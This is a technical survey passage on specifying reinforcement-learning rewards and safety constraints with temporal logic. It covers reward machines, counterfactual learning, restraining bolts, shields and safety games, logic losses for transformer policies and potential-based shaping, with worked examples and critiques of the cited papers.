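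Suppose the agent earns 1 on completing the task and the discount factor is 0.9. If the best route from a pair takes k moves, the pair's value is 0.9ᵏ⁻¹:

| Automaton state | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no key | – | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| key held | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | – |

In cell 2, both the value and the best action depend on whether the agent has the key. Without the key, going left is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and going right 0.48. With the key, going left is worth 0.73 and going right 0.90. A policy for the product can choose the better action in each case.

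### Learning without a model

Brafman and colleagues studied planning, where the transition probabilities are known, and left reinforcement learning to future work. In 2019, De Giacomo and colleagues showed that learning with LTLf or LDLf rewards reduces to learning in the product MDP, even if the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the reward formulas. Since the product is an MDP, Q-learning works without modification.

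This doesn't require constructing the product. After each move, the environment returns the next state s′, the labelling function gives L(s′), and a small program updates the automaton's state and issues the reward. The agent then makes an ordinary Q-learning update in a table indexed by cell, automaton state and action. It spends no time learning about pairs of cell and automaton state that its episodes never reach.

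Learning can still be slow, because the reward comes only at the end. Suppose the table starts with all zeros, the learning rate is 1, and the agent happens to take the six-move route in every episode. The first success changes only the entry for going right in cell 3 with the key. The second changes the entry for cell 2 with the key, and so on back along the route. The agent needs six successes before the entry for its first move is above zero.

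### When to judge the formula

The corridor example pays the agent once and then ends the episode. Brafman and colleagues' definition pays after every move at which the trace so far satisfies the formula. A designer can also pay only at the end of the episode. These choices reward different behaviour, as an episode with the trace ∅, {key}, ∅, {door}, ∅, {lava} shows. It has five moves, and each payment is 1, without discounting:

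| When the agent is paid | Total for G ¬lava | Total for F(key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬lava |
|---|---|---|
| After every move at which the trace so far satisfies the formula | 4 | 2 |
| At the first such move only | 1 | 1 |
| At the end of the episode, if the whole trace satisfies the formula | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the agent when the automaton first accepts does not work for G ¬lava. A single safe step satisfies the formula, so the agent gets the full reward on its first move and has no reason to avoid lava afterwards. The "respond" pattern G(a → F b) has the same problem, because any trace without an a satisfies it.

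In the running task, the automaton first accepts when the agent reaches the door, and the agent keeps its reward even if it walks into lava two moves later. A designer can fix this by ending the episode at the door, where the trace satisfies the formula. But if a real robot still has to get home from the door, training that ends there leaves out the danger on the way back, so the formula should include the return trip, as in F(key ∧ F(door ∧ F home)) ∧ G ¬lava. Formulas such as F(a ∧ F b) don't have this problem, because once a trace satisfies them, no later step can change that.

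Rewarding the agent after every move suits G ¬lava much better. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that stays off lava forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and one that touches lava on its fifth move earns 3.44. In the running task, the agent would earn 1 per move from the door onwards for as long as it avoids lava. The "respond" pattern is harder to reward this way. If a robot earns 1 for every step at which no coffee request is open, it misses several rewards each time someone asks for coffee, so it has an incentive to avoid people who might ask.

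To reward only complete traces, Brafman and colleagues add an action *stop*, which makes a new proposition *done* true and after which no action is available. They then replace each formula φ with done ∧ φ. Read literally, done ∧ φ requires *done* to be true at the first step, so the formula they need is F done ∧ φ. An agent that can stop at any time can satisfy G ¬lava by stopping immediately. If a time limit ends the episode instead, the agent has to avoid lava until the end. The best action may then depend on how much time is left, so strictly speaking the state should include a clock.

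### Reward machines

A DFA only accepts or rejects, so rewarding the agent exactly once takes extra work. In *LTL and Beyond* (2019), Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues do this by adding a clause to the task formula. Their office robot must fetch coffee and bring it to the office without stepping on decorations. The clause requires that, after getting the coffee, the robot is in the office at the last step and at no earlier one. Without this clause, a robot that stayed in the office would be rewarded repeatedly.

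It is simpler to attach the reward to the transitions of the automaton. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced reward machines for this purpose. A *simple* reward machine has a finite set U of states, an initial state u₀, a set of terminal states that end the episode, a function that gives the next state for each state and label, and a function that gives a number, the reward, for each state and label. A reward machine for the running task needs only three states:

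| State | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no key | ∅ or {door} | no key | 0 |
| no key | {key} | key held | 0 |
| no key | {key, door} | over | 1 |
| key held | ∅ or {key} | key held | 0 |
| key held | {door} or {key, door} | over | 1 |
| no key or key held | any label with lava | over | 0 |

Success and failure both lead to the terminal state "over", because the machine has paid by then and no longer needs to distinguish them.

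In the general definition of a reward machine, given in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), each state of the machine outputs a reward function r(s, a, s′) instead of a number. The reward can then include a small penalty at every step for the force a simulated robot applies, which the labels don't record. A one-state machine can express any Markovian reward. A machine with more states can distinguish any finite number of classes of histories that regular expressions describe, but it can't count visits to a place without limit.

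Camacho and colleagues show how to convert DFAs into reward machines. For a pair (φ, r), the machine keeps the DFA's states and transitions, outputs r on every transition into an accepting state and outputs 0 on all others. For several pairs, it tracks all the DFAs at once and outputs the sum of their rewards. They prove that the machine gives the same reward as the original formulas on every history. It gives a reward after every move that leaves a formula satisfied, but making the accepting states terminal makes it give the reward only once.

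The same conversion works for LDLf, formulas about the past, regular expressions and parts of some programming languages, since all of these can be converted to DFAs. Camacho and colleagues therefore propose reward machines as a common format. A learning method designed for reward machines then works for any language that can be translated into them.

### One machine for several rewards

Adding up the rewards can also reduce the number of states needed. For example, with the pairs (F a, 1) and (G ¬a, 1), every trace satisfies exactly one formula, so the total reward is 1 after every move. A single state is enough to produce this reward, while the two DFAs have two states each, or four combinations in total.

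In *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers* (2020), De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues build on this with a transducer, an automaton that produces an output at every step, in this case the total reward. They combine the machines for all the formulas and minimise the result, which may merge states that differ only in which formula earned the reward. The minimised machine never has more states than the combination of the separate DFAs. In their extreme example, the number of added states falls from at least the order of n! to the order of n. But the automata in that example all count the same steps together, so most of the n! combinations could never occur and the practical saving would be smaller.

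They also propose *monitoring rewards*, whose value depends on whether the formula is temporarily true, temporarily false, permanently true or permanently false. "Permanently" means that no continuation of the trace can change the formula's truth value. In the running task's DFA, the formula is temporarily false in "no key" and "key held", temporarily true in "done", because entering lava would still make it false, and permanently false in "lava". A designer could give a reward of −1 per move until the task is done, 0 afterwards and −100 for entering lava. The automaton needs no extra states, because its current state already determines which of the four cases holds.

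De Giacomo and colleagues rewrite several textbook reward functions in this form but report no learning experiments. For balancing a pole on a cart, they give a reward of 1 for each step at which G ¬failure is temporarily true. Their taxi example contains a mistake. It is meant to give a penalty of 10 for each illegal pick-up or drop-off, and it applies the penalty when F bad_action is temporarily true. But F bad_action becomes permanently true after one bad action, so the agent never receives the penalty. The formula F(bad_action ∧ ¬X true) would work, since it is true only when the latest action was bad. Specialists in the logic made this mistake, so a reward derived from a formula still needs testing.

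### Learning for every automaton state at once

An agent that learns in the product MDP treats "cell 3 without the key" and "cell 3 with the key" as unrelated states. If it walks from cell 3 to the door without the key, it learns only that this gives no reward. But the designer has the reward machine, which also determines what would have happened with the key. The agent would still have reached the door, the machine would have moved from "key held" to "over", and the reward would have been 1.

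Toro Icarte and colleagues' 2018 method, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), uses this information. After each real move from s to s′ with action a, it updates the Q-values for every non-terminal state u of the machine:

Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α [r_u + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a)]

Here u′ is the state that the machine would enter from u on the label L(s′), and r_u is the reward it would output. If u′ is terminal, the term with the maximum drops out. For the move from cell 3 to the door, the updates use these experiences:

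| Machine state before the move | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| no key (the real one) | no key | 0 |
| key held (counterfactual) | over | 1 |

The agent can therefore learn how to get to the door before it has found the key. Once it finds the key, it may already know part or all of the remaining route.

The 2020 paper reformulates the method as *counterfactual experiences for reward machines* (CRM), in which the program generates one experience per machine state and passes them all to a standard learning algorithm. This algorithm must be *off-policy*, as Q-learning is, meaning it can learn from moves its current policy would not have made. QRM and CRM make identical updates when values are stored in tables. With neural networks, QRM trains a separate network for each machine state, while CRM trains one network that takes the machine state as an input.

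Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning with CRM still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof relies on the fact that the environment's transition probabilities do not depend on the machine state, so a counterfactual experience has the same distribution as a real one.

How much this helps depends on the environment. If the door is physically locked, the environment state has to record whether the agent has the key. An agent without the key can't open the door, so its failed attempts don't produce the label {door}, and the method has nothing to reuse. The counterfactual updates would still be correct, but they would apply to pairs of environment and machine states that never occur, such as an environment state in which the agent lacks the key paired with the machine state "key held".

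### Splitting the task into options

Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a task into smaller ones. Toro Icarte and colleagues' version, *hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines* (HRM), learns one policy, called an option, for each transition between machine states. In the running task, one option goes from "no key" to "key held" and another from "key held" to "over". An option gets a bonus when it causes its transition, and all the options learn from every move through counterfactual experience. A higher-level policy learns which option to use next. If a robot needs both coffee and mail, this policy learns to choose the option for whichever is closer first.

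The options make learning faster because each has a nearer goal. But the result can be suboptimal, because each option is trained to finish its own part as early as possible, whatever follows. Suppose a map has two keys. One is 2 moves from the start but 10 moves from the door, and the other is 3 moves from the start and 4 from the door. The option for fetching a key takes the agent to the nearer one, so the whole task takes 12 moves instead of 7. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 0.31 instead of 0.53. More training won't help, since there is only one option for fetching a key and it is already optimal for its own reward. CRM avoids this problem because it learns the value of the whole remaining task.

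### Experiments in grids and simulations

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods in four environments. Their baseline was a standard algorithm that also sees the machine's state. Since the baseline has the same memory, the comparison measures what the agent gains from sharing experience between machine states.

The *office world* is a small grid where the office robot's four tasks are to deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol four locations, always without stepping on the decorations. In 60 runs, the agents switched between the tasks after every episode. CRM quickly learned to solve all four optimally, well ahead of plain Q-learning. HRM improved faster at first but settled on suboptimal policies. When the agents trained only on delivering both items, CRM still did best, but by a smaller margin.

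The *craft world* is a grid inspired by Minecraft, with ten tasks, including the earlier one with wood, iron and a factory. On ten random maps with six runs each, the gap was much larger, and plain Q-learning had little chance of learning the tasks.

In the *water world*, the agent steers a ball around a box and must touch moving balls of given colours in a set order. Positions and speeds are real numbers, so the agents used neural networks. On ten maps with two runs each, CRM again reached the best policies, both when one network learned all ten tasks and when it learned only the strict sequence "red, green, blue".

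The last environment is *HalfCheetah*, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. In the first of its two tasks, the runner has 1,000 steps and receives a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. By the end of training, CRM averaged 9 laps and HRM about 6. With HRM, the runner went at full speed to each point and overshot, while with CRM it learned to brake before turning. The baseline did no better than random, even after 30 million steps. In the second task, the runner has to reach a distant point by passing several markers in a row. HRM did best, arriving in under 90 steps, because its options receive a bonus at every marker and running at full speed is the right strategy. CRM was unreliable and needed 120 steps in some runs. Before the last marker, the agent would not have received the final reward in any machine state, so the counterfactual experiences contained little new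 information.

In an earlier comparison, Camacho and colleagues also found that sharing experience helped. Over 30 runs in each of the office, craft and water worlds, QRM learned much faster than Q-learning. Extra rewards for progress through the machine improved QRM further in the office and craft worlds, but not in the water world.

The scores in these papers are not directly comparable. Camacho and colleagues used discounted reward, which penalises small delays heavily. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that, with a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that takes 104 steps instead of 100 scores only 0.66 of the optimum. They switched to average reward per step, which gives the same policy 0.96.

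CRM and HRM also do more computation per step, as the average run times show:

| Experiment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office world, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Craft world, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23 hours | 37 hours |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

With ten tasks, the program generates an experience for every state of all ten machines after each move. In the experiments with neural networks, CRM also trained on larger batches than the baseline, in proportion to the number of machine states, so some of its advantage there may come from more training per step. The experiments did not include a baseline with the same amount of training. The extra computation matters less on a real robot, where moves are usually scarcer than computing time. In a fast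 simulator, the baseline could use the time it saves to collect many more episodes, though the 30 million fruitless steps in HalfCheetah suggest that this is sometimes not enough.

### Correct labels and a given machine

All of these methods assume that someone supplies the machine and that the labelling function makes no mistakes. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the second assumption unrealistic for many real-world problems. Methods for learning the machine from experience already existed when they wrote, but those methods also needed a correct labelling function.

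Mistakes in the labels are serious because their effect on the automaton's state can persist. Suppose the key detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step. After 50 steps, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A single false alarm moves the automaton from "no key" to "key held", and it has no transition back. The agent then heads for the door without the key and, if the door isn't locked, receives the reward for a task it hasn't done. A false alarm from the lava detector would end the task as a failure. With counterfactual experience, one wrong label produces wrong updates for several machine states at once.

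## From 2018: safety requirements as penalties and as blocked actions

An agent that touches lava permanently fails the running task, F(key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬lava. To keep the agent off the lava, a designer can penalize it for going there or block the actions that could take it there. Since 2018, researchers have developed both approaches for requirements written as formulas.

### Violations that later steps can repair

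Once a trace violates a *safety requirement*, no continuation can satisfy it. The rejecting sink is therefore the only non-accepting state of the minimal DFA that a trace can end in, because the agent could still repair the violation from any other non-accepting state.

| Requirement | Violation that later steps can repair | Permanent violation |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬lava | none | the agent touches lava |
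| F door | no door yet | none |
| G(a → F b) | an a still waits for its b | none |
| ¬a U b | neither a nor b yet | a comes before b |
| (¬a U b) ∨ G ¬a | none | a comes before b |

Adding "∨ G ¬a" to ¬a U b removes the demand for b and leaves a pure safety requirement.

The choice between strong and weak next can have the same effect. For example, the rule "after a fault, stop at the next step" can be written G(fault → X stop). With strong next, a trace that ends on the fault violates the formula, but adding one step with the label {stop} makes the trace satisfy it. With weak next, the trace that ends on the fault already satisfies the formula, and the agent violates it only by taking another step without stopping, so only this version is a safety requirement.

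*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot in an office building that must never enter the conference room while the room is busy. The paper's formula has the form G busy → ¬conference. By the usual convention, G applies just to "busy" here, so the formula only requires that if the room is busy at every step, the robot is not in it at the first step. The intended rule needs brackets, as in G(busy → ¬conference).

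The formula alone determines whether a violation is repairable in this sense. If the key falls down a shaft, the DFA stays in "no key", although the agent can no longer get the key. An agent sliding towards lava has not yet violated G ¬lava, even if it can't stop. To catch such cases in time, a designer needs a model of the environment as well as the automaton.

### How large a penalty has to be

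The simplest deterrent is a negative reward when the automaton enters the rejecting sink. The agent then weighs this penalty against the reward for the task. Suppose reaching the door earns 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent can choose between two routes. The long route takes seven moves and is safe, so it is worth 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. The short route takes three moves, but on the second move the agent slips into lava with probability 0.1, which ends the episode with a penalty of c. The short route is therefore worth

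0.9 × 0.9² − 0.1 × 0.9 × c = 0.729 − 0.09c

This is more than 0.53 when c is below about 2.2. With a penalty of 2, the optimal policy ends up in lava in one episode out of ten.

A larger penalty fixes this example, but the agent still has to touch lava to learn about the penalty. That is acceptable in a simulator, but usually not on a real robot.

### Restraining bolts

*Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) treats a restraining bolt as a device with its own sensors, through which an outside authority rewards or penalises the agent. The name comes from Star Wars, where owners attach such a device to a droid to limit its actions (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020, *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents*).

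The agent's sensors report some facts about the world, written s, and the bolt's sensors report others, written ℓ. The formulas refer only to ℓ, which the agent never observes. After each move:

1. The agent receives s′ and its ordinary reward.
2. The bolt reads ℓ′ and updates the DFA of each formula from q to δ(q, ℓ′).
3. The bolt sends the agent the new DFA states, plus the reward for every formula that the trace so far satisfies.

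The agent then learns as in the product MDP, with (q, s) as its state. Favorito notes that the bolt can send the DFA states as arbitrary numbers, as long as different states get different numbers. The agent needs one extra input for these numbers, but no information about what they mean. The bolt's designer needs to know only roughly how large the agent's own rewards are, to scale the bolt's rewards to match. Favorito leaves the choice of scale open, although it matters a good deal, as the example with the two routes shows.

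This separation lets the same bolt work with different agents, and the agents can have cheap sensors. De Giacomo and colleagues reported results for three simulated environments:

| Environment | Agent's sensors | Bolt's sensors | Requirement | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4 × 6 bricks, paddle can shoot | paddle position, ball position and direction | which bricks remain | clear the columns from left to right | 5 minutes |
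| Breakout, 4 × 5 bricks, paddle only moves | same | same | same | 1 hour |
| Sapientino, robot moves in all four directions | position and heading | colour of the cell, whether the robot beeped | beep on two cells of each colour, in a fixed order of colours | 3 minutes |
| Sapientino, robot has to turn and drive | same | same | beep on all three cells of each colour, in the same order | 1 hour |
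| Cocktail party | positions of the robot, people, drinks and snacks | each person's identity, age and items received | one drink and one snack per person, no alcohol for minors | 3 minutes |

Breakout is a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Sapientino is an educational game for children in which a small robot visits coloured cells on a 5 × 7 grid, with three cells in each of seven colours. The party had two guests, so the robot had to make four deliveries, which it learned to do correctly after about a minute. All the agents used n-step Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that here bases each update on up to 100 consecutive rewards. They also received extra rewards for progress through the automaton.

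The 2018 experiments also included ten tasks in a grid inspired by Minecraft, and De Giacomo and colleagues published those results in 2020. They describe several restraining bolts, including one against forbidden actions, such as trying to use a tool when none is nearby. Training took 5 minutes for the agent that moves in all directions and 15 minutes for the one that turns and drives.

These experiments show that an agent can learn to satisfy requirements about facts it can't observe. They don't show how reliably it does so, because the experimenters chose each time limit so that the agent always found a policy that met the requirement. The plots show the score of the best policy found so far, so any later decline isn't visible. The papers don't report the number of violations during training or compare the results with those of an agent that lacks the automaton's state. De Giacomo and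 colleagues say that they guarantee nothing during or after training. A restraining bolt may even include a requirement that the agent is physically unable to meet.

### A missing assumption in the main theorem

The main theorem about restraining bolts says that the agent loses nothing by learning from (q, s) alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these pairs is supposed to find a policy that is optimal even among policies that use the whole history of pairs. The proof starts from a larger MDP with states (q, s, ℓ) and tries to show that the value of a state does not depend on ℓ. It observes that q′ follows from q and ℓ′, without ℓ, and concludes that

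P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a)

The observation is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because ℓ′ can depend on ℓ. For example, a brick that is missing now will still be missing at the next step.

A small counterexample shows that the theorem itself fails without a further assumption. An agent walks from a start cell to a cell with an arrow and then to a junction, where one exit leads to a door and the other to lava. The environment picks which exit is which at random on the agent's first move, and the arrow points to the door. The agent's sensors report the arrow's direction only in the arrow's cell, and at the junction they report only "junction". The bolt's sensors also detect which exit leads to lava, and the bolt gives a reward of 1 for satisfying F door ∧ G ¬lava.

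When the agent reaches the junction, the DFA is still in its initial state, so the pair (q, s) is the same in every episode. A policy that depends only on this pair finds the door with probability 1/2, while one that remembers the arrow always finds it. The theorem's definition of a solution permits policies with this kind of memory. The example meets the theorem's stated conditions because the agent's action determines the probabilities of the next s and ℓ, and s on its own forms an ordinary MDP.

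The proof works if the probabilities of the next q and s depend only on the current q, s and action, and not on the hidden facts ℓ. The value of a pair (q, s) then cannot depend on ℓ either. Breakout does not meet this condition, because the ball's path depends on which bricks remain and the automaton need not record individual bricks. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the Breakout experiment, although the agent learned the task. The long updates of n-step Sarsa may have helped, because they rely less on the estimated value of the next pair.

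Later versions do not state the assumption. The 2020 paper repeats the theorem and refers readers to the earlier proof, and Favorito reproduces the proof in 2022 with the same step. He says the method differs from learning with partial observations because the hidden facts can still be observed and the agent just doesn't use them. But this makes no difference for the agent at the junction. He leaves the question of when the separation is effective to future work.

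A designer who notices the problem can often fix it by adding another formula. In the example, adding the pair (F arrow_left, 0) is enough, where arrow_left is true when the agent is in the arrow's cell and the arrow points left. This formula gives no reward, but its DFA records whether arrow_left has been true, and the agent receives that DFA's state too.

Favorito does name a different strong assumption, that the agent and the bolt read their sensors at the same moments. If the bolt reads its sensors more often than the agent moves, "next" in a formula no longer refers to the agent's next step. A 2023 follow-up on *preemptive restraining bolts* instead reduces the memory by using formulas about the past, whose automata are smaller in the worst case.

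### Shields and the safety game

A shield blocks dangerous actions before the agent can take them. *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) describes the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a system that keeps the agent safe during and after learning.

To build a shield, the designer needs a DFA for the safety requirement and an abstract model of the environment. The model lists, for each state s and action a, every state s′ that could come next. It doesn't need probabilities, and it can leave out anything irrelevant to safety.

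The DFA and the model together define a *safety game*. A position in the game is a pair (s, q). The agent picks an action, and an imaginary opponent picks the next state s′ from the model's list. The DFA moves to δ(q, L(s′)), and the agent loses if this is the rejecting sink. The positions from which the agent can avoid losing forever form the *safe region*, which a program finds by repeated removal:

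1. Start with all positions in which q is not the rejecting sink.
2. Remove every position in which each action could lead to a position outside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

The procedure always stops because there are finitely many positions. The shield then permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the safe region. Every position in the region has at least one such action, since step 2 would otherwise have removed that position.

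Take this grid for the running task:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | start | floor | floor | door |
| Bottom row | floor | ice and key | ice | lava |

On the floor, every move works as intended. On ice, any move can fail, and the agent then slides one cell to the right. For G ¬lava, the DFA has only one state besides the sink, so the positions are simply the cells. The program begins with all cells except the lava:

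- In the first round, it removes the ice in column 3, where any move could end in lava.
- In the second round, it removes the ice in column 2, where any move could end in column 3.
- In the third round, it removes nothing, because every remaining cell has a move that stays on the floor or at the door.

The safe region is the top row and the floor cell in the bottom row. The shield blocks moving right from that floor cell and moving down from the top row in columns 2, 3 and 4.

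Checking only one step ahead would not be enough. It would let the agent step onto the ice in column 2, since no move from there leads directly into lava. But the agent could then slide to column 3, where no move is safe.

When a requirement depends on past events, the safe region can depend on the automaton's state. Suppose a robot must disinfect itself before entering a laboratory, and it stands on a slippery cell next to the entrance. That cell is in the safe region if the robot has already disinfected itself, but may be outside it otherwise.

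### What a shield guarantees

If the agent starts in the safe region, every permitted action keeps it there, so it never violates the requirement. This holds from the first training episode, however bad the agent's policy is, but only if the model's list includes everything that can happen. If the floor in column 4 is wet and the agent can slip down from the door into lava, a shield computed from the model above will not prevent it.

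The agent can still use Q-learning, since blocking some actions in some states leaves an ordinary MDP. With enough exploration, Q-learning converges to the best policy the shield permits, provided that the agent's state contains everything the shield uses. Some shields replace a dangerous action after the agent chooses it instead of ruling it out beforehand. The learning algorithm should then update the Q-value of the executed action, or it will credit the dangerous action with the result of the safe one.

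The shield also has to stay on after training. If the Q-table starts at zero and every move gives a reward of -1, the Q-values of the permitted actions become negative, while those of the blocked actions stay at zero because the agent never tries them. Without the shield, the agent would then prefer the blocked actions.

In the ice grid, the shield makes the task impossible because the key lies outside the safe region, even though the actual risk might be small. If a move on ice fails with probability 0.1, an agent that fetches the key and leaves the ice as fast as it can ends up in lava only if two moves in a row fail, which has a probability of 0.01. The safety game leaves out these probabilities and lets an imaginary opponent always choose the worst outcome. A designer could instead block only actions whose risk exceeds some threshold, but this requires accurate probabilities, and small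 risks add up. With a risk of 0.01 in each of 100 episodes, the probability of at least one accident is about 63%.

A shield can't enforce a requirement like F door either, because an agent that walks back and forth forever never takes an action that makes F door impossible. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety requirement. For example, "if the episode lasts 20 steps, the door is open by then" is permanently violated once the deadline is missed. The safe region then contains only positions from which the agent can reach the door in time even with the worst possible outcomes of its actions. If the starting position isn't in that region, the shield can't guarantee that the agent will meet the deadline.

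### Constraints on policies that generate sequences

Restraining bolts and shields are both designed for agents that learn by acting. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded episodes. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* applies LTLf to two offline methods, the Trajectory Transformer and the Decision Transformer. Both use the type of neural network behind language models to predict an episode piece by piece. A Trajectory Transformer predicts states, actions and rewards, and can plan by searching through predicted episodes. A Decision Transformer predicts actions that should lead to a given return.

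Normally, training only makes the network imitate the recorded data. The 2026 method adds a *logic loss*, a number that is large when the network's own episodes tend to violate the formula:

1. A translator turns the formula into a DFA, which accepts only episodes that contain an end marker.
2. During training, the network generates a batch of complete episodes. Each generated symbol is a set of probabilities concentrated on one value, so that small changes to the network cause small changes in the result.
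3. A version of the DFA written as matrices tracks the probability of being in each state and gives the probability of acceptance.
4. The logic loss is −log P, where P is the average probability of acceptance over the batch.

Training then minimises α × (logic loss) + (1 − α) × (imitation loss), where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose the formula is G ¬bomb and a generated episode enters a bomb cell with probability 0.1 at each of three steps. The probability of being in the accepting state falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, so the logic loss is −ln 0.729 ≈ 0.32. If the network reduces the risk per step to 0.01, the logic loss falls to 0.03.

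The experiments use *ColourBomb*, a grid world from a 2025 paper on probabilistic shielding, in which the agent has to reach one of several goals. Bombs and goals end the episode, and every step has a small cost. The experimenters tried seven positive values of α, from 0.01 to 0.8, with three runs each. These are the results without the logic loss and with the best α:

| Network and formula | α | Formula satisfied | Goal reached | Bomb hit | Return |
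|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, either formula | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1.46 |
| Decision Transformer, either formula | 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 0% | −0.78 |
| Trajectory Transformer, G ¬bomb | 0 | 35.3% | 1.8% | 64.7% | −0.93 |
| Trajectory Transformer, G ¬bomb | 0.8 | 49.9% | 2.7% | 47.0% | −0.79 |
| Trajectory Transformer, G ¬bomb ∧ F goal | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 64.7% | −0.93 |
| Trajectory Transformer, G ¬bomb ∧ F goal | 0.1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 65.0% | −0.90 |

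The Decision Transformer improved abruptly as α increased. Up to α = 0.4 it hit a bomb every time, at 0.6 it avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, and at 0.8 it did both. Because the rates were exactly 0% or 100%, each trained network probably followed much the same path in every test episode. The perfect score may therefore reflect very few different paths, and the baseline was also extremely weak.

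With the safety formula, the Trajectory Transformer still hit a bomb in nearly half the episodes. With the combined formula, it satisfied the requirement in fewer than one episode in twenty, and a difference of 2.9 percentage points is weak evidence because it comes from the best of seven settings. The paper does not explain the gap between the two networks. The gap may exist because a Trajectory Transformer also predicts the states, so it can reduce the logic loss by wrongly predicting that a dangerous move ends in a safe cell.

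Return is a poor measure of success here, because the Decision Transformer that always reached a goal and the Trajectory Transformer that reached one in 2.7% of episodes had almost the same return.

The automaton could also be used while the network generates actions, to rule out sequences that violate the formula, but the paper leaves this to future work. Such a filter would resemble a shield, but if it relied on the network's own predictions of the next state, its safety would depend on how accurate those predictions were.

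### Choosing between the approaches

| | Restraining bolt | Shield | Logic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements it can handle | any LTLf or LDLf formula | safety requirements | any LTLf formula |
| Violations during training | yes, the agent learns from them | none, if the model is right | none, as the agent doesn't act, but the recorded data may contain some |
| Violations after training | possible | none, if the model is right and the shield stays on | possible |
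| Knowledge of the environment | none, but the experiments used simulators | every possible outcome of each action, as far as it matters for safety | none, but it needs recorded episodes |
| Cost to the main task | depends on the size of the bolt's rewards | can block the best route or the only one | depends on α |

None of these papers compares the approaches experimentally on the same task. The ColourBomb study includes neither a shield nor a bolt and leaves a comparison with established safety methods to future work.

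For the running task, a designer can combine a shield that enforces G ¬lava with a reward machine for F(key ∧ F door), which rewards the agent for opening the door. The size of a lava penalty then doesn't matter, because the agent never enters lava. In the ice grid, the designer would still have to move the key or accept some risk. The shield also depends on correct sensor readings. If a sensor places the agent on the floor when it is on the ice, the shield uses the wrong position and may permit a move that ends in lava.

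## From 2019: rewarding partial progress through the automaton

An agent that receives a reward only when the automaton accepts may train for a long time before it gets any. Suppose a task has five steps, and an untrained agent has a 10% chance of completing each step once it has completed the previous one. On average, it completes the whole task in one episode out of 100,000, and every other episode has a return of zero. The automaton's state changes after each completed step, so a program can use it to reward partial progress. The difficulty is doing this without changing which policy is best.

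### Potential-based shaping

A *potential* Φ assigns a number to each automaton state. When the automaton goes from q to q′, or stays where it is, the agent receives the ordinary reward r plus two extra terms:

r + γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding such terms to an MDP's rewards doesn't change the set of optimal policies. The potential in their theorem is a function of the MDP's state. The product MDP's state includes the automaton state q, so the theorem also covers Φ(q).

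The main step of the proof is short. Over an episode with automaton states q₀, q₁, …, q_H, the discounted extra terms add up to

[γΦ(q₁) − Φ(q₀)] + γ[γΦ(q₂) − Φ(q₁)] + … + γᴴ⁻¹[γΦ(q_H) − Φ(q_H₋₁)] = γᴴΦ(q_H) − Φ(q₀)

because everything in between cancels. The starting state q₀ does not depend on the policy. If Φ(q_H) is zero, shaping therefore changes the return of every episode by the same amount, −Φ(q₀), and the ranking of policies stays the same. The argument also works from any later point in the episode. There it shifts the Q-values of all actions by −Φ(q), so the best action remains the best.

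The potential has to be zero at the end of an episode, whatever state the automaton is in. Suppose that in the corridor "key held" has potential 1, the other states have potential 0, and the agent can stop at any time. An agent that fetches the key in two moves and stops on the third finishes in "key held". If the program uses the potential of that state, the extra terms add up to 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, which is more than the 0.59 for opening the door. The optimal policy is then to stop with the key. If the program sets the final potential to zero, stopping cancels the bonus for the key, and opening the door is best again. An episode that never ends doesn't need this rule, because γᴴΦ(q_H) shrinks towards zero as H grows.

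*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that the classical guarantee also assumes the potential stays fixed while the agent learns. A potential that depends only on the automaton's state meets this condition as long as the automaton does not change during training.

### Solving the automaton as a small decision process

Camacho and colleagues had earlier based potentials on the number of transitions to the nearest accepting state. In 2019 they proposed computing the potential from the reward machine by treating the machine itself as an MDP in which the agent chooses the next label. Their method sets v(u) = 0 for every machine state u, then repeatedly replaces v(u) with the largest value of "reward + γv(next state)" over all labels until the values stop changing. This takes little compute because it doesn't involve the real environment.

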